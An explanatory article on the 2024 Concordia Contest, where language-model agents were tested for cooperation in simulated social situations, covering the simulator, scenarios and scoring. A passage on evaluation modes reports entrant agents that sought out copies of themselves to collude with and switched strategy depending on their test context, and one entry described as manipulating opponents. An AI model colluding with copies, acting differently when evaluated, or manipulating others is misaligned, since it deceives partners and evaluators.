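# The Concordia Contest and other competitions for cooperative language-model agents

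## Why the contest was held

The Concordia Contest was a 2024 competition for AI agents that run on large language models. Each entrant wrote one agent, and the organisers put it into simulated social situations with unfamiliar partners, such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. To do well, an agent had to find outcomes that left it and its partners better off. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, and Google DeepMind ran the contest with researchers from MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London. The contest was part of NeurIPS, one of the largest yearly conferences on machine learning, and followed a 2023 contest there called Melting Pot, which tested cooperation among agents that learned by trial and error.

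### Language-model agents and scaffolds

A language model takes in text and returns text. It keeps nothing between calls, so on its own it has no record of what a trading partner promised an hour ago. A language-model agent makes up for this with extra code around the model, called the scaffold, which manages the agent's memory, prompts and choice of actions.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), the contest's final report, represents an agent as LLM(f(o)). The observation o is a text description of what the agent has just seen or heard. The scaffold f may add memories, do calculations or rule out options before passing the result to the model, whose answer becomes the agent's next action. A scaffold can also call the model several times in one turn. A merchant's scaffold might log every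 earlier offer, calculate the profit on each, ask the model to guess the seller's lowest price, and only then ask it for a bid.

Entrants submitted only the scaffold, f. Every agent ran on the same model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. Smith and colleagues give fairness as one reason, since a richer team could otherwise have paid for a better model. The other reason is that when everyone uses the same model, differences between models cannot explain why one agent beats another. Because the contest ranked scaffolds on a single small model, its results are weak evidence about how well the strongest models of the day would have cooperated.

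### Mixed motives

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a founding text of the field, sorts situations by how far the parties' interests agree. In a game of pure common interest, whatever helps one player helps the others. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Everything in between is a mixed-motive situation, where the parties' interests only partly overlap.

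In a simple example with illustrative numbers, two villages face raiders, and each can send guards to a shared patrol or keep them at home. Sending guards subtracts 3 from a village's own result. Each group of guards on patrol makes both villages safer, which adds 2 to each village's result. The table gives village A's net result first and village B's second.

| | B sends guards | B keeps them home |
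|---|---|---|
| **A sends guards** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A keeps them home** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B sends guards, A gets 1 by sending its own and 2 by keeping them home. If B keeps its guards home, A gets −1 by sending its own and 0 by keeping them home. Either way, A does better by 1 if it sends nobody, and the same is true for B. So two villages that each act in their own interest get 0 each, when both could have got 1 by sending guards. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

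The incentives change if the villages face the same choice every season. Suppose B will stop sending guards for good once A has let it down. A then gains 1 in the season when it cheats and loses 1 in every later season, so cheating leaves A worse off, provided that A expects the arrangement to last and believes B's threat. Many of the skills the organisers wanted to test matter here: keeping promises, returning favours, guarding a reputation and punishing cheats. *The Concordia Contest*, the official NeurIPS abstract, adds skills such as negotiation and choosing partners. Agents that use language can do these things by talking, as people do, but they can also lie.

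Dafoe and colleagues argue that AI research had neglected such situations. Many of its best-known results with several players came from games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. These games are unusually easy to work with because a player can choose the strategy with the best worst-case result, regardless of the opponent. In a mixed-motive game, the right move often depends on the partner. Dafoe and colleagues also used keywords to roughly sort the multi-agent work that papers cited. Pure conflict made up around 10–15% of this work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. A share of 10–15% is high given how rare pure conflict is among possible games. If two players have two options each and rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and nearly all of them contain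 some common interest.

Smith and colleagues saw a similar gap in 2024. They said the usual benchmarks either kept an agent's partners fixed or set agents against each other in outright competition. Tests of language models' social abilities mostly measured one skill at a time.

### Cooperative intelligence

*Concordia Contest 2024*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's public page for the contest, defines cooperative intelligence as how well an agent can reach its own goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", in many environments and with many partners. An agent that gives everything away does not meet this definition, because it fails at its own goals. Neither does one that gets rich by cheating or one that cooperates only with copies of itself.

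The demand for breadth goes back to 2007, when Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Smith and colleagues add a wide range of co-players and restrict the test to situations in which an agent does well only if it finds and uses chances for mutual gain. This restriction lets them avoid an old problem in economics, how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. It also means that the contest measured skill at cooperation that benefits the agent. Their definition does not cover an agent's willingness to cooperate at a lasting loss to itself.

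Cooperative intelligence also differs from alignment, the effort to make an AI system want what its users intend. Dafoe and colleagues take each party's goals as given and ask how parties with different goals can do well together. Two AI assistants might each be perfectly loyal to their own village and still leave both villages with 0.

### The foundation and its aims

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had eight authors, five of whom went on to work with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which lists them on its website as trustees or advisers. The charity dates from June 2021, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder, committed $15 million to it. The foundation makes grants and runs events. It spent about £1.7 million in 2024, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*.

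The Cooperative AI Foundation called the subject urgent in a strategy statement from September 2024, the month the contest opened, because AI agents were starting to act in the world and would increasingly deal with one another. It said that only a tiny part of AI research studied these interactions, and that systems that are safe individually may still do harm together. The foundation also thought that universities, AI companies and governments were paying too little attention to the problem.

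Shared tests were part of the remedy from the start. In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues called for tasks where success depends on cooperative skill and researchers can measure that skill. The Cooperative AI Foundation planned to give grants for work that included new test environments and "metrics of cooperative success", and it mentioned prizes and tournaments as things it might try. It also admitted that nobody had yet fully defined the skills it wanted to promote. This was a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because if two research groups each announced a more cooperative agent but measured cooperation differently, nobody could tell which group was right.

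Before the contest, the organisers said they aimed to advance the field, build consensus on metrics for cooperation, and involve more researchers. Afterwards, the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 post, *Concordia Contest*, gave the primary goal as building a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models. The secondary goal was to learn from entrants' agents which designs lead to more cooperation. The post does not list consensus on metrics as a goal. This omission matters when judging the contest, because the contest could meet both later goals even if nobody else adopted its scoring method.

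The Cooperative AI Foundation says it wants "differential progress", meaning faster advances in skills that reliably raise everyone's welfare than in skills that also help an agent manipulate or coerce. It did not think more cooperation was always good, because AI systems that work well together might collude against people. Skill at understanding others also helps with deception, and the means of committing to an agreement can be used to commit to a threat. The contest's list of skills does not divide neatly into these two groups. Sanctioning, for example, can help enforce both fair and unfair arrangements.

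### Why a contest rather than a benchmark

The foundation could have published a benchmark, a fixed set of test situations with a scoring rule, instead of holding a contest. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, argue that a contest not only produces a performance standard but also checks methods as part of the event and brings researchers from different disciplines into contact. That contact probably mattered a lot to the foundation, because its main goal was to build a community.

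*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) makes the most forceful general case for contests. Once a test is public, its contents can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect memorisation. Every major language model that Sculley and colleagues had tried had learned the standard test datasets from Kaggle, a contest platform, in detail. In a contest, many independent teams face the same hidden task at the same time, so it is new to all of them. Sculley and colleagues have a stake in this conclusion because they work or have worked at Kaggle, which Google owns. Their own examples also show that contests can leak answers. In a contest on finding alien signals in radio data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so entrants could get the answers from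 the timestamps. Sculley and colleagues argue that competing teams find such flaws quickly.

This argument applies to Concordia only in part. Entrants could not see the final test situations while they built their agents, but some of those situations were based on textbook problems, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, that appear in any language model's training data. The settings, the number of players and the partners were new. The organisers have since released the code and the situations so that others can repeat the results, and by Sculley and colleagues' strict standard, a test published online no longer counts as hidden.

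A better reason for holding a contest is that a test of cooperation needs partners. When one group writes the whole test, it also writes the partners, which are likely to reflect that group's ideas about how a reasonable agent behaves. Independent entrants supply partners that the organisers did not design. Concordia used such partners in its last round, where the leading entries played with one another.

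Unlike benchmarks, contests have a deadline that shuts out good ideas that arrive late. Sculley and colleagues respond that when they pooled Kaggle submissions, the result was hardly better than the top entries alone, which suggests that the entrants had already found most of what there was to find. But Kaggle contests often draw thousands of teams, and Concordia was far smaller, so this is weaker evidence that its entrants did the same.

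A contest can also become a field's way of settling disputes. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks, Practical issues* (2024) cites CASP, a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. Specialists in protein structure now treat CASP as the standard forum for judging new methods, and a research group more or less has to enter to gain recognition. CASP probably best shows what "consensus on metrics" would mean for cooperation, though it had many rounds in which to earn its position.

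The conference also imposed some checks. Under its 2024 rules, NeurIPS reviewed each proposed competition in advance, including whether its scoring was sound. The following year, organisers had to submit a paper on the results and justify any departure from the original proposal, which the reviewers could see. By contrast, a group that publishes its own benchmark can usually change the scoring after first seeing the results, and outsiders may never know.

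### Partners, prizes and timetable

The foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest, and staff from both were among the organisers. Before the contest, the foundation ran a hackathon on 6–8 September 2024 with Apart Research, an AI safety research group. *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), describes the hackathon as an optional warm-up in which teams could get used to the software and compete for a share of $2,000.

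The main contest offered $10,000 in prizes, and top performers could also become co-authors of the report. To widen access, the organisers set aside $10,000 for travel and $50,000 in computing credits for entrants from under-resourced and under-represented groups. In the end contestants received $33,000 in computing support.

According to the final report, the development phase ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024, though early announcements had given 31 October as the end date. During this phase, entrants could submit an agent once every 24 hours to Codabench, a website that hosts such competitions, and get an automatic score. The scores appeared on a public leaderboard but did not count towards the final ranking. Final submissions were due on 19 November, and the organisers then ran the agents in the situations they had held back.

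Every finalist had to show its source code to the organisers, who could withhold prizes from anyone unwilling to publish it. Without the code, the organisers could have ranked the agents but would have learned little about why one design cooperated better than another. Smith's *Winner Announcement* took place at the contest's NeurIPS session on Sunday 15 December 2024. The full report, which many of the entrants co-wrote, followed a year later in the conference's datasets and benchmarks track.

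## The Concordia simulator and the five situations

Concordia, the software behind the contest, is a free Python library for simulating social situations in text. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues presented it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) as a tool for social scientists simulating groups of people and for developers testing apps on simulated users. Their examples include a small-town election in which one character spreads disinformation about a candidate, and four friends snowed in at a pub, two of whom are arguing over a crashed car. They also suggested using the library to study social dilemmas, as the contest did.

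Concordia's design comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In those games, a player might say they want to climb a wall, and a person called the game master decides whether they succeed and tells everyone what happened. Concordia gives this job to a program that runs on a language model. Players can therefore attempt anything they can put into words, and the programmer doesn't have to list every move in advance. The drawback is that outcomes depend partly on the language model's judgement.

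### One turn, step by step

As an invented example, suppose an agent plays Rosa, a worker whose boss has just cut wages. Her turn would run as follows.

1. The game master works out what Rosa can perceive and sends it to the agent as text. The text might mention that the daily wage is now 4 coins and that two colleagues are arguing by the gate. It would leave out a private talk in the boss's office.
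2. The agent adds this observation to its long-term memory, a growing collection of sentences. Everything that has ever happened to Rosa would not fit into one prompt, so pieces of code called components search the memory for whatever matters now. One component might fetch a colleague's promise to strike, and another might ask the language model to summarise Rosa's plans.
3. The agent joins the components' outputs into a single text and asks the language model what Rosa would do next. Depending on the situation, the answer can be free text, a choice from a list or a number. Here it might be that Rosa walks out and calls on the others to follow. So far this is only an attempt.
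4. The game master consults its own memory and its record of the world, reasons about the likely outcome and writes down what happened, for example that Rosa walked out and one colleague followed. If Rosa had tried to spend money she did not have, the game master could have told the agent that the action was invalid.
5. The game master stores the event, updates quantities such as money or votes, and informs any other players who would have noticed.
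6. In the contest, a language-model scoring component then turned the outcomes into points, using criteria specific to each situation.

The players take their turns in random order. The library can also process all the turns at once, which is much faster, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this often leads to inconsistencies. Each conversation runs as a smaller game inside the main one, and when the conversation ends, the memories it produced go back to the main game.

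Vezhnevets and colleagues write the core of this process as three random draws from a language model p:

- Component update: zᵢ ~ p( · | fᵢ(z, m))
- Action: a ~ p( · | fₐ(z))
- Event: e ~ p( · | fₑ(w), a)

m is the agent's long-term memory, z is the current output of all its components, and zᵢ is the output of one component. w, which replaces a second z in the original, stands for the outputs of the game master's components. Each f is code that turns its inputs into a prompt. The formulas show that the game master works much like an agent. The main difference is that its output is treated as fact rather than as an attempt.

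An agent can therefore lose points because of a bad ruling. Concordia reduces this risk by storing important quantities, which Vezhnevets and colleagues call grounded variables, in ordinary code rather than relying on a model to keep track of them. But an exact record of Rosa's wages does not help if the game master wrongly writes that she went to work.

### What entrants wrote

Entrants wrote the scaffold, the f in LLM(f(o)), which consisted of the agent's components and the code that joins their outputs into a prompt. They could not change the model, the game master or the character the agent had to play. Smith and colleagues report that teams could design or train their agents as they liked, but that agents could not use plug-ins, databases or other outside help during the evaluation.

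The organisers provided a starter notebook named after three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. According to March and Olsen, people generally act as if they had asked themselves what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Vezhnevets and colleagues expected language models to answer these questions fairly well because they learned from enormous amounts of human writing.

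The contest organizers gave each copy of an agent its own life history, including memories, personality traits and a place in society. In Concordia's standard method, a language model writes a backstory from a few facts, such as age and gender, and some randomly chosen traits. It then writes formative memories from different ages. Entrants did not know which characters their agents would play, so the same scaffold had to work for both a timid villager and a stubborn merchant. When Vezhnevets and colleagues released the library, they had not yet checked whether agents behave in line with their assigned traits.

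This emphasis on character fits awkwardly with a contest that scored results. Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that Concordia agents have no built-in measure of success to maximise. They choose an action because it is what their character would do, without comparing the consequences of the alternatives. CBMM likewise described the entrants' task as designing agents that could role-play people who need to cooperate in groups that include strangers. But a proud merchant who turns down a good offer may be in character and still earn nothing. To score well, a scaffold had to make the agent take account of payoffs as well as personality, either through its prompts or by calculating the payoffs in code.

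### One small model for everyone

The organisers chose Gemma 2 after comparing it with other models, including Llama and Mistral, and finding that it gave the best performance for its cost. Cost matters a lot because these simulations call the model many times. If five agents each make 10 calls per turn, for instance, a 20-turn game needs 1,000 calls, not counting the game master's. The organisers had to run such games for every team in many situations.

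Even with a shared model, a team could have gained an unfair advantage by using more computing, for example by having its agent ask the same question a hundred times and take the most common answer. The rules therefore set a strict limit on the number of calls an agent could make per step, and the organisers also limited the length of prompts and answers. Smith and colleagues compare the limit on calls to a weight category in sport. Because of this limit, the organisers also knew in advance how long the evaluation could take and how much it could cost.

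Scores from different weeks were hard to compare, even though everyone had the same model and call limit. Entrants complained that mid-contest changes to the evaluation model had disrupted their baselines, and the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that the Concordia code kept changing while teams were submitting agents.

Using a single small model also limited what researchers could learn from the contest. Smith and colleagues say that the language models sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, which made cooperation harder to study. If an agent promises to strike and then goes to work, it may have decided to betray its colleagues, or the model may have lost track of the promise. Both cases produce the same score, although only the first reflects the agent's willingness to cooperate.

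The game master probably had the same weakness, since it seems to have run on Gemma 2, as the agents did. Smith and colleagues list access to that model as the only special computing requirement for repeating their experiments. A stronger model would have made the game master's rulings more dependable without favouring any team, but it would have cost more to run.

The best scaffold for Gemma 2 may not be the best for another model. Code that calculates the profit on each offer helps a model that is bad at arithmetic but adds little to one that is good at it. A scaffold with long, complicated instructions might fail on a small model and do well on a large one. Running all the entries again on a second model would have tested this, but Smith and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources.

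### The five situations

The contest used five substrates. A substrate is the rules and setting of a situation, without the particular agents in it. Smith and colleagues formally describe it as a game without rewards, made up of the possible states of the world, what each player can observe and do, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The organisers made new versions of each substrate by changing the time, the place and the number of players.

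Language models already know the Prisoner's Dilemma from their training data, and the stories also help with this problem. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, many researchers think a test can still be valid if a different story hides the same incentives. In a story about a strike or a quarrel over fruit prices, the agent at least has to work out what sort of problem it faces.

**Reality Show** is the closest of the five to textbook game theory. Contestants on a television show play a series of small games, and before each one they can discuss what they will do. One game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Another is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both crash if neither does, so cooperation means giving way and the temptation is to bully the other driver into doing it.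 In the third game, the Stag Hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Nobody gains by abandoning partners who turn up for the stag, but hunters may still go after hares if they doubt that the others will turn up.

An agent therefore has to judge a promise by the game being played. A player who promises to cooperate in a Stag Hunt has good reason to keep the promise if the others believe it, but in a single Prisoner's Dilemma the player gains by breaking it. Because the show has several rounds, a reputation for honesty can still be worth protecting.

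**Pub Coordination** has the least conflict. A group of friends chooses where to spend the evening, and each friend has a favourite pub but also wants company. To cooperate, they have to agree on one pub, even if it is not everyone's first choice. Each friend is tempted to insist on a favourite and hope that the others give in, but if everybody does this, they spend the evening apart. Pubs can also close unexpectedly without everyone knowing, so a cooperative agent has to pass on news of a closure and change its plans when it hears of one.

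In **Haggling**, two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over fruit in several rounds. Suppose a seller paid 2 coins for an apple and a buyer can resell it for 5. Any price between 2 and 5 leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to 3 coins. Cooperation means reaching a deal within that range. Each side is tempted to hold out for a larger share, but if both hold out too long, they get nothing. An agent that accepts every offer also does badly, because some offers lie outside the range.

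One published game log shows how hard this can be to judge. An agent playing a merchant called Maeve Parsnipvale said that the apples on sale were bruised and had cost her two coins each. She asked for one and a half coins, then lowered the price to one and a quarter after the buyer, Linnea, offered one. A language model that summarised the log praised this as flexible and cooperative. But if the stated cost was true, Maeve was offering to sell at a loss, which is poor bargaining by the contest's definition of cooperative intelligence. The stated cost may also have been a bluff, or something Gemma 2 made up.

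**State Formation** expands the two-village problem from the previous section into a longer story. Village elders negotiate an alliance against raiders, and each village then has to contribute to the common defence. Cooperation means reaching an agreement and keeping it, but an elder may be tempted to promise guards and then keep them at home. The elders also have to satisfy influential people in their own villages, and may be tempted to put those people's wishes first when they conflict with the alliance. In one log, an agent playing Ella, who speaks for the village of Cavrupek, asked Victoria to support an alliance with Logan and wanted to settle joint patrols before discussing cultural exchange.

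In **Labor Collective Action**, workers decide each day whether to strike. The other characters include a boss, who may cut wages, and a labour organiser. If enough workers strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's pay. Workers cooperate by joining the strike, but they are tempted to keep earning while others take the risk.

### The strike in numbers

Smith and colleagues based the division between cooperative and uncooperative choices on work by the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied either-or decisions whose payoff depends on how many other people make the same choice. Whether to join a strike is one such decision, illustrated below with invented numbers.

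Rosa is one of five workers. Anyone who works today earns 4 coins, and anyone who strikes earns nothing. If at least three workers strike, the boss raises the wage to 7 coins for everybody, including those who stayed at work. Otherwise, the wage stays at 4. Either way, everyone then works for four more days. The table shows Rosa's total earnings over the five days.

| Other workers on strike | Rosa strikes | Rosa works | Better for Rosa |
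|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 20 | Work |
| 2 | 28 | 20 | Strike |
| 3 or 4 | 28 | 32 | Work |

If nobody strikes, each worker earns 20 coins, and if everybody strikes, each earns 28. All five therefore prefer a full strike to no strike. But Rosa gains by striking only if exactly two others strike, because only then does her choice decide the outcome. If fewer others strike, she gives up a day's pay without raising the wage, and if more do, she would get the higher wage anyway.

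This game has stable outcomes both with and without cooperation, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma. If nobody strikes, no worker gains by striking alone. If exactly three strike, no striker gains by going back to work, since the strike would fail, and neither of the other two gains by joining. The two who keep working earn 32 coins each, while the strikers earn 28. So the workers may agree that there should be a strike and still argue about who has to go without pay.

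Rosa usually has to decide whether to strike without knowing what the others will do. Striking always costs her 4 coins today, and if her choice is decisive, it gains her 3 coins on each of the four remaining days, or 12 in total. She should therefore strike if the chance of being decisive is more than 4/12, or one in three. With only two days left after the strike, the chance would have to be more than two in three, and with one day left, she could never recover the 4 coins.

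Without talking, the workers would rarely meet this condition. If each of the other four strikes independently with probability q, the chance that exactly two strike is 6q²(1 − q)², which is greater than one in three only if q is between about 38% and 62%. If Rosa thinks her colleagues are very likely or very unlikely to strike, she does better by working. Talking can solve this problem because three workers who trust each other can agree to strike together, and each then knows that the strike depends on her. An organiser's persuasiveness and a worker's record of keeping promises are therefore valuable.

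Free-riding also stops being profitable if colleagues can impose a penalty worth more than 4 coins on anyone who works through a successful strike, for example by refusing to help that person later. In a situation that lasts several days, workers have time to carry out such threats, although punishing someone may leave the punishers worse off too.

No fixed rule does well in all of these cases. An agent that always strikes loses money when its colleagues don't join, and an agent that never strikes can ruin a strike that needed one more person. The example also shows a problem for the contest's designers, because a newcomer among four committed strikers earns the most by going to work. Smith and colleagues say that in their situations such defection typically reduced an agent's own score as well as everyone's welfare. For this to hold in the strike, the real payoffs or the other workers' reactions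 must usually have made free-riding less profitable than it is in this example.

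## How the contest defined and scored cooperation

In the strike, a worker can earn more by letting colleagues take the risk, so a contest that only adds up earnings may reward agents that don't cooperate. Smith and colleagues set out a formal protocol for measuring cooperation, which they call an ideal standard, but the contest followed it only in part. Under the protocol, an agent's score depends on how many players cooperate, whereas the organisers ranked agents by their own earnings.

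### From one agent to many

The protocol builds on Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which put their definition of intelligence into mathematical form. An agent is a rule, π, that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The agent's result V in an environment is the total reward it can expect:

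V = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here rᵢ is the reward in round i. Legg and Hutter then combine the results from every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones.

In this scheme, anyone the agent meets is just another part of the environment. Smith and colleagues separate the rules and setting (the substrate) from the other players, so that they can test how well an agent copes with a change in either. They model a substrate E as a "partially observable stochastic game without rewards". Each player sees only some of what is going on, and chance can affect what happens next. In symbols, E = ⟨S, O, A, p⟩, where:

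- S is the set of possible states of the world. One state might be that two workers are on strike and the wage is 4 coins.
- O is the set of possible observations. It equals O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ, where n is the number of players and Oᵢ contains everything player i might observe.
- A is the set of possible actions, which combines A₁ to Aₙ in the same way.
- p : S × A → Δ(S × O) takes the current state and everyone's actions, and gives the probability of each possible next state and set of observations. The symbol Δ means "probability distributions over".

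A player's strategy, πᵢ, must give the probability of each action in Aᵢ after any history of that player's observations and actions. A language-model agent meets this condition almost automatically, because it can respond to any text.

Unlike Legg and Hutter's environments, E contains no reward to specify which outcomes are good, so the score has to come from outside E.

### Resident and visitor modes

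The organisers turn a substrate into a test by adding partners. A scenario is G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩, where ρ (rho) is the partners' strategy, called the background strategy, and m is the mode. In resident mode, most players use the entrant's strategy π and a minority use ρ. In visitor mode, most use ρ and a minority use π.

Both modes come from *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which describes the test behind the 2023 contest. Researchers could train their agents on a substrate for as long as they liked, so only the partners were new in the test. In Concordia, the details of the substrate changed too.

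Smith and colleagues want a cooperative agent to have three properties, which they base on evolutionary game theory, the study of whether a new kind of behaviour can spread through a population. The agent should resist players who do not cooperate, keep its cooperation stable where possible, and change its behaviour only to adopt a better form of cooperation. The modes test these properties.

| Mode | Partners | Property tested |
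|---|---|---|
| Resident | Uncooperative | Cooperation survives the arrival of a few players who do not cooperate |
| Resident | Cooperative | Cooperation stays stable among players who cooperate in different ways |
| Visitor | Cooperative | The agent notices how the majority cooperates and adapts to it |

Suppose a group of friends takes turns choosing the pub, and a newcomer is used to voting. Either method works if everyone uses it, so the newcomer should learn to take turns. But this scenario tests only part of the third property. If the group always went to a pub that most of them disliked, voting would be better, yet an agent that fitted in might still score well. A full test would also need situations where the newcomer should try to change the group's habits.

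Testing an agent in only one mode could be misleading. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) points out that one agent taking too much of a shared resource may do little harm, whereas many such agents can ruin it. The strike in the previous section is similar. An agent that always goes to work earns 32 coins as a visitor among four committed strikers. In resident mode, with four copies of this agent and one striker, the strike fails and each copy earns 20. The agent's average over the two modes is therefore 26, lower than the 28 that an agent that always strikes earns in each.

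An agent that could tell the modes apart would do better still, averaging 30 by striking alongside its copies and working when it was among strangers. Some entrants tried to exploit the difference. Smith and colleagues describe one agent, Sherlock, that looked for copies of itself to collude with and switched strategies between modes, and another, Secret AIgent, that tried to recognise its copies so that they could cooperate. Both finished in the bottom third of the main ranking, but a more capable model might carry out the idea better.

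### The ideal score

Before testing any agents, the designers divide the possible strategies in each situation into cooperative and uncooperative ones. The protocol then scores an agent with strategy π in scenario G. The score, s(G, π), is a real number based on the proportion of all players, including the agent's partners, who end up cooperating together. If four of five workers strike, the proportion is 80%.

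Because the score also counts the partners, an agent gets credit for persuading a reluctant colleague to strike, but also for partners who would have struck anyway. A free-rider among four committed strikers scores 80%, while an excellent organiser among four stubborn colleagues might score only 40%. The score is useful for comparing agents in the same scenario, but not for comparing one agent's results across scenarios.

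The protocol has no rule for combining scores from different scenarios. Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its simplicity, and Trivedi and colleagues average across scenarios, weighting each by its probability of being chosen. Without such a rule, an agent that is good at bargaining can rise or fall in the ranking depending on how many bargaining scenarios the organisers write.

### The veil of ignorance

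Entrants had to write their agents without knowing the exact situations or partners in the final test, which made it harder to tailor an agent to them. During play, the agent had to work out what cooperation meant in each new situation. Smith and colleagues call the entrants' lack of knowledge a "veil of ignorance", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it, so that nobody could design the rules to suit themselves.

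Smith and colleagues also use the phrase for the characters' life histories, which entrants could not plan for. This use is closer to Rawls's, since an entrant's agent might turn out to be almost anyone. But the people in Rawls's thought experiment might end up among the worst-off, which gives them a reason to care about everybody. Entrants knew their ranking depended on their own agents' results, so they had a reason to make an agent adaptable but little reason to make it fair, except perhaps to its own copies.

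During the development phase, entrants tested their agents on public scenarios with cooperative partners in both modes. The evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, with partners the organisers had written but not revealed. By comparison, Trivedi and colleagues used 51 held-out scenarios in the 2023 Melting Pot contest.

The held-out scenarios were new versions of the same five substrates, and the organisers had explained the protocol to entrants. An agent could therefore have a general plan for strikes or haggling, even if it had never met these particular workers or merchants. The contest tested how well such plans transferred to new details and partners, but gave much less evidence of how an agent would handle an unfamiliar type of problem.

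Several participants reported much higher scores in development than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been too closely fitted to the public scenarios. The agents' returns could also have fallen because some of the held-out scenarios, unlike the public ones, had uncooperative partners who offered them less.

### What the contest actually ranked

The contest depended on the assumption that, in situations Smith and colleagues call "cooperation-eliciting", an agent does well if, and only if, it takes opportunities for mutual gain. If this is true, an agent's own return measures how good it is at cooperating, so nobody has to count how many players cooperate.

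The organisers ranked the entries by their individual returns, as a shortcut for measuring cooperation. Before the contest, the Cooperative AI Foundation had said that agents would have to cooperate to get high returns. It had made the same assumption about the 2023 contest on its *Cooperative AI Contest* page, but some entrants in that contest got high scores without cooperating.

Two of the invented examples from the previous section show that an agent's returns may not reflect how cooperatively it acts. In the first two rows below, an agent joins or abandons four committed strikers. In the other two, it sells an apple that cost it 2 coins to a buyer who can resell it for 5.

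| What the agent does | Players cooperating | Agent's return | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the strike | 5 of 5 | 28 | 140 |
| Goes to work | 4 of 5 | 32 | 144 |
| Sells the apple for 3.50 | 2 of 2 | 1.50 | 3 |
| Sells the apple for 4.50 | 2 of 2 | 2.50 | 3 |

The agent earns more by going to work, although this lowers the proportion of players who cooperate. In the apple trade, both prices count as successful cooperation, but the harder bargainer earns more. This was deliberate, as the organisers labelled some scenarios as tests of negotiation, which they defined as scenarios where agents must get "the best outcome possible for themselves" by communicating.

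The table also shows a problem with the ideal score. The players' combined total is lower when all five workers strike than when four do, because the fifth striker gives up a day's pay without affecting the wage. The total is highest, at 148 coins, when exactly three workers strike. The share of players who cooperate is therefore not a reliable measure of social welfare either.

An agent can do well by free-riding, without seeking mutual gain. It can also seek mutual gain and still do poorly. A seller who closes every possible deal but always accepts 2.10 coins finds all the mutual gains and earns only a tenth of a coin from each. Smith and colleagues say that defection typically lowered an agent's own score. If so, returns were a reasonable guide in most cases, but this is a weaker claim than that an agent does well only if it seeks mutual gain.

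At least one team seems to have seen the contest differently, describing its entry, peace_agent, as an adversarial agent that manipulated opponents' reasoning in a "zero-sum competitive environment". Participants also complained that the ratings sometimes conflicted with their intuitive idea of cooperation.

Some evidence fits Smith and colleagues' assumption. They had a language model rate the agents' behaviour for traits such as fairness and empathy, and higher ratings tended to go with higher returns. But this could also happen if agents that wrote clearer and more consistent text did better on both measures. A stronger test would be to calculate the proportion of cooperative players in the same games and check whether it produces a similar ranking. Other researchers could do this because the organisers have released the agents and scenarios.

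### Why the organisers used returns

Concordia's organisers took their approach from Melting Pot. Trivedi and colleagues define a group's cooperative intelligence as the average return per focal agent across a set of scenarios that elicit cooperation. They use social welfare, the sum of every player's return, only to decide which behaviour counts as cooperative and which scenarios to include. The score gives an agent no extra credit for making its partners better off.

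Agapiou and colleagues had a good reason not to use everyone's total return as the main score in Melting Pot, which includes games of pure conflict where the total is zero however the agents behave. Concordia had no such games. But adding up returns would still have required comparing one player's gain with another's, which is an old problem. It would also have made the ranking depend on whether a language model scored a boss and a worker on the same scale.

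Checking whether the background players do worse when the focal agents arrive, as Agapiou and colleagues suggest, would have been simpler and avoided both problems. This compares the background players with themselves, so nobody has to weigh a boss's gain against a worker's loss. The Concordia game master already calculated the background players' scores, so the organisers could have used them to flag agents that did well by making those players worse off, without changing how they calculated returns.

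### Willingness, ability and framing

Even if returns and cooperation always rose together, a score would not show why an agent cooperated. The NeurIPS abstract for the contest says that both the "propensity and ability" of agents to cooperate will matter, but returns combine the two. An agent that wanted a fair deal but miscalculated its profit would score lower than one that cared only about itself and saw that a deal was profitable.

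Mistakes can also look like cooperation. An agent that goes on strike may be loyal to its colleagues, or it may have failed to notice that it would earn more by working. Legg and Hutter saw a related problem in tests that use rewards, which don't separate an agent's ability to solve a task from its ability to learn what the task is. Similarly, a Concordia agent that promises to strike and then goes to work may have broken its promise deliberately, or it may have misunderstood the task.

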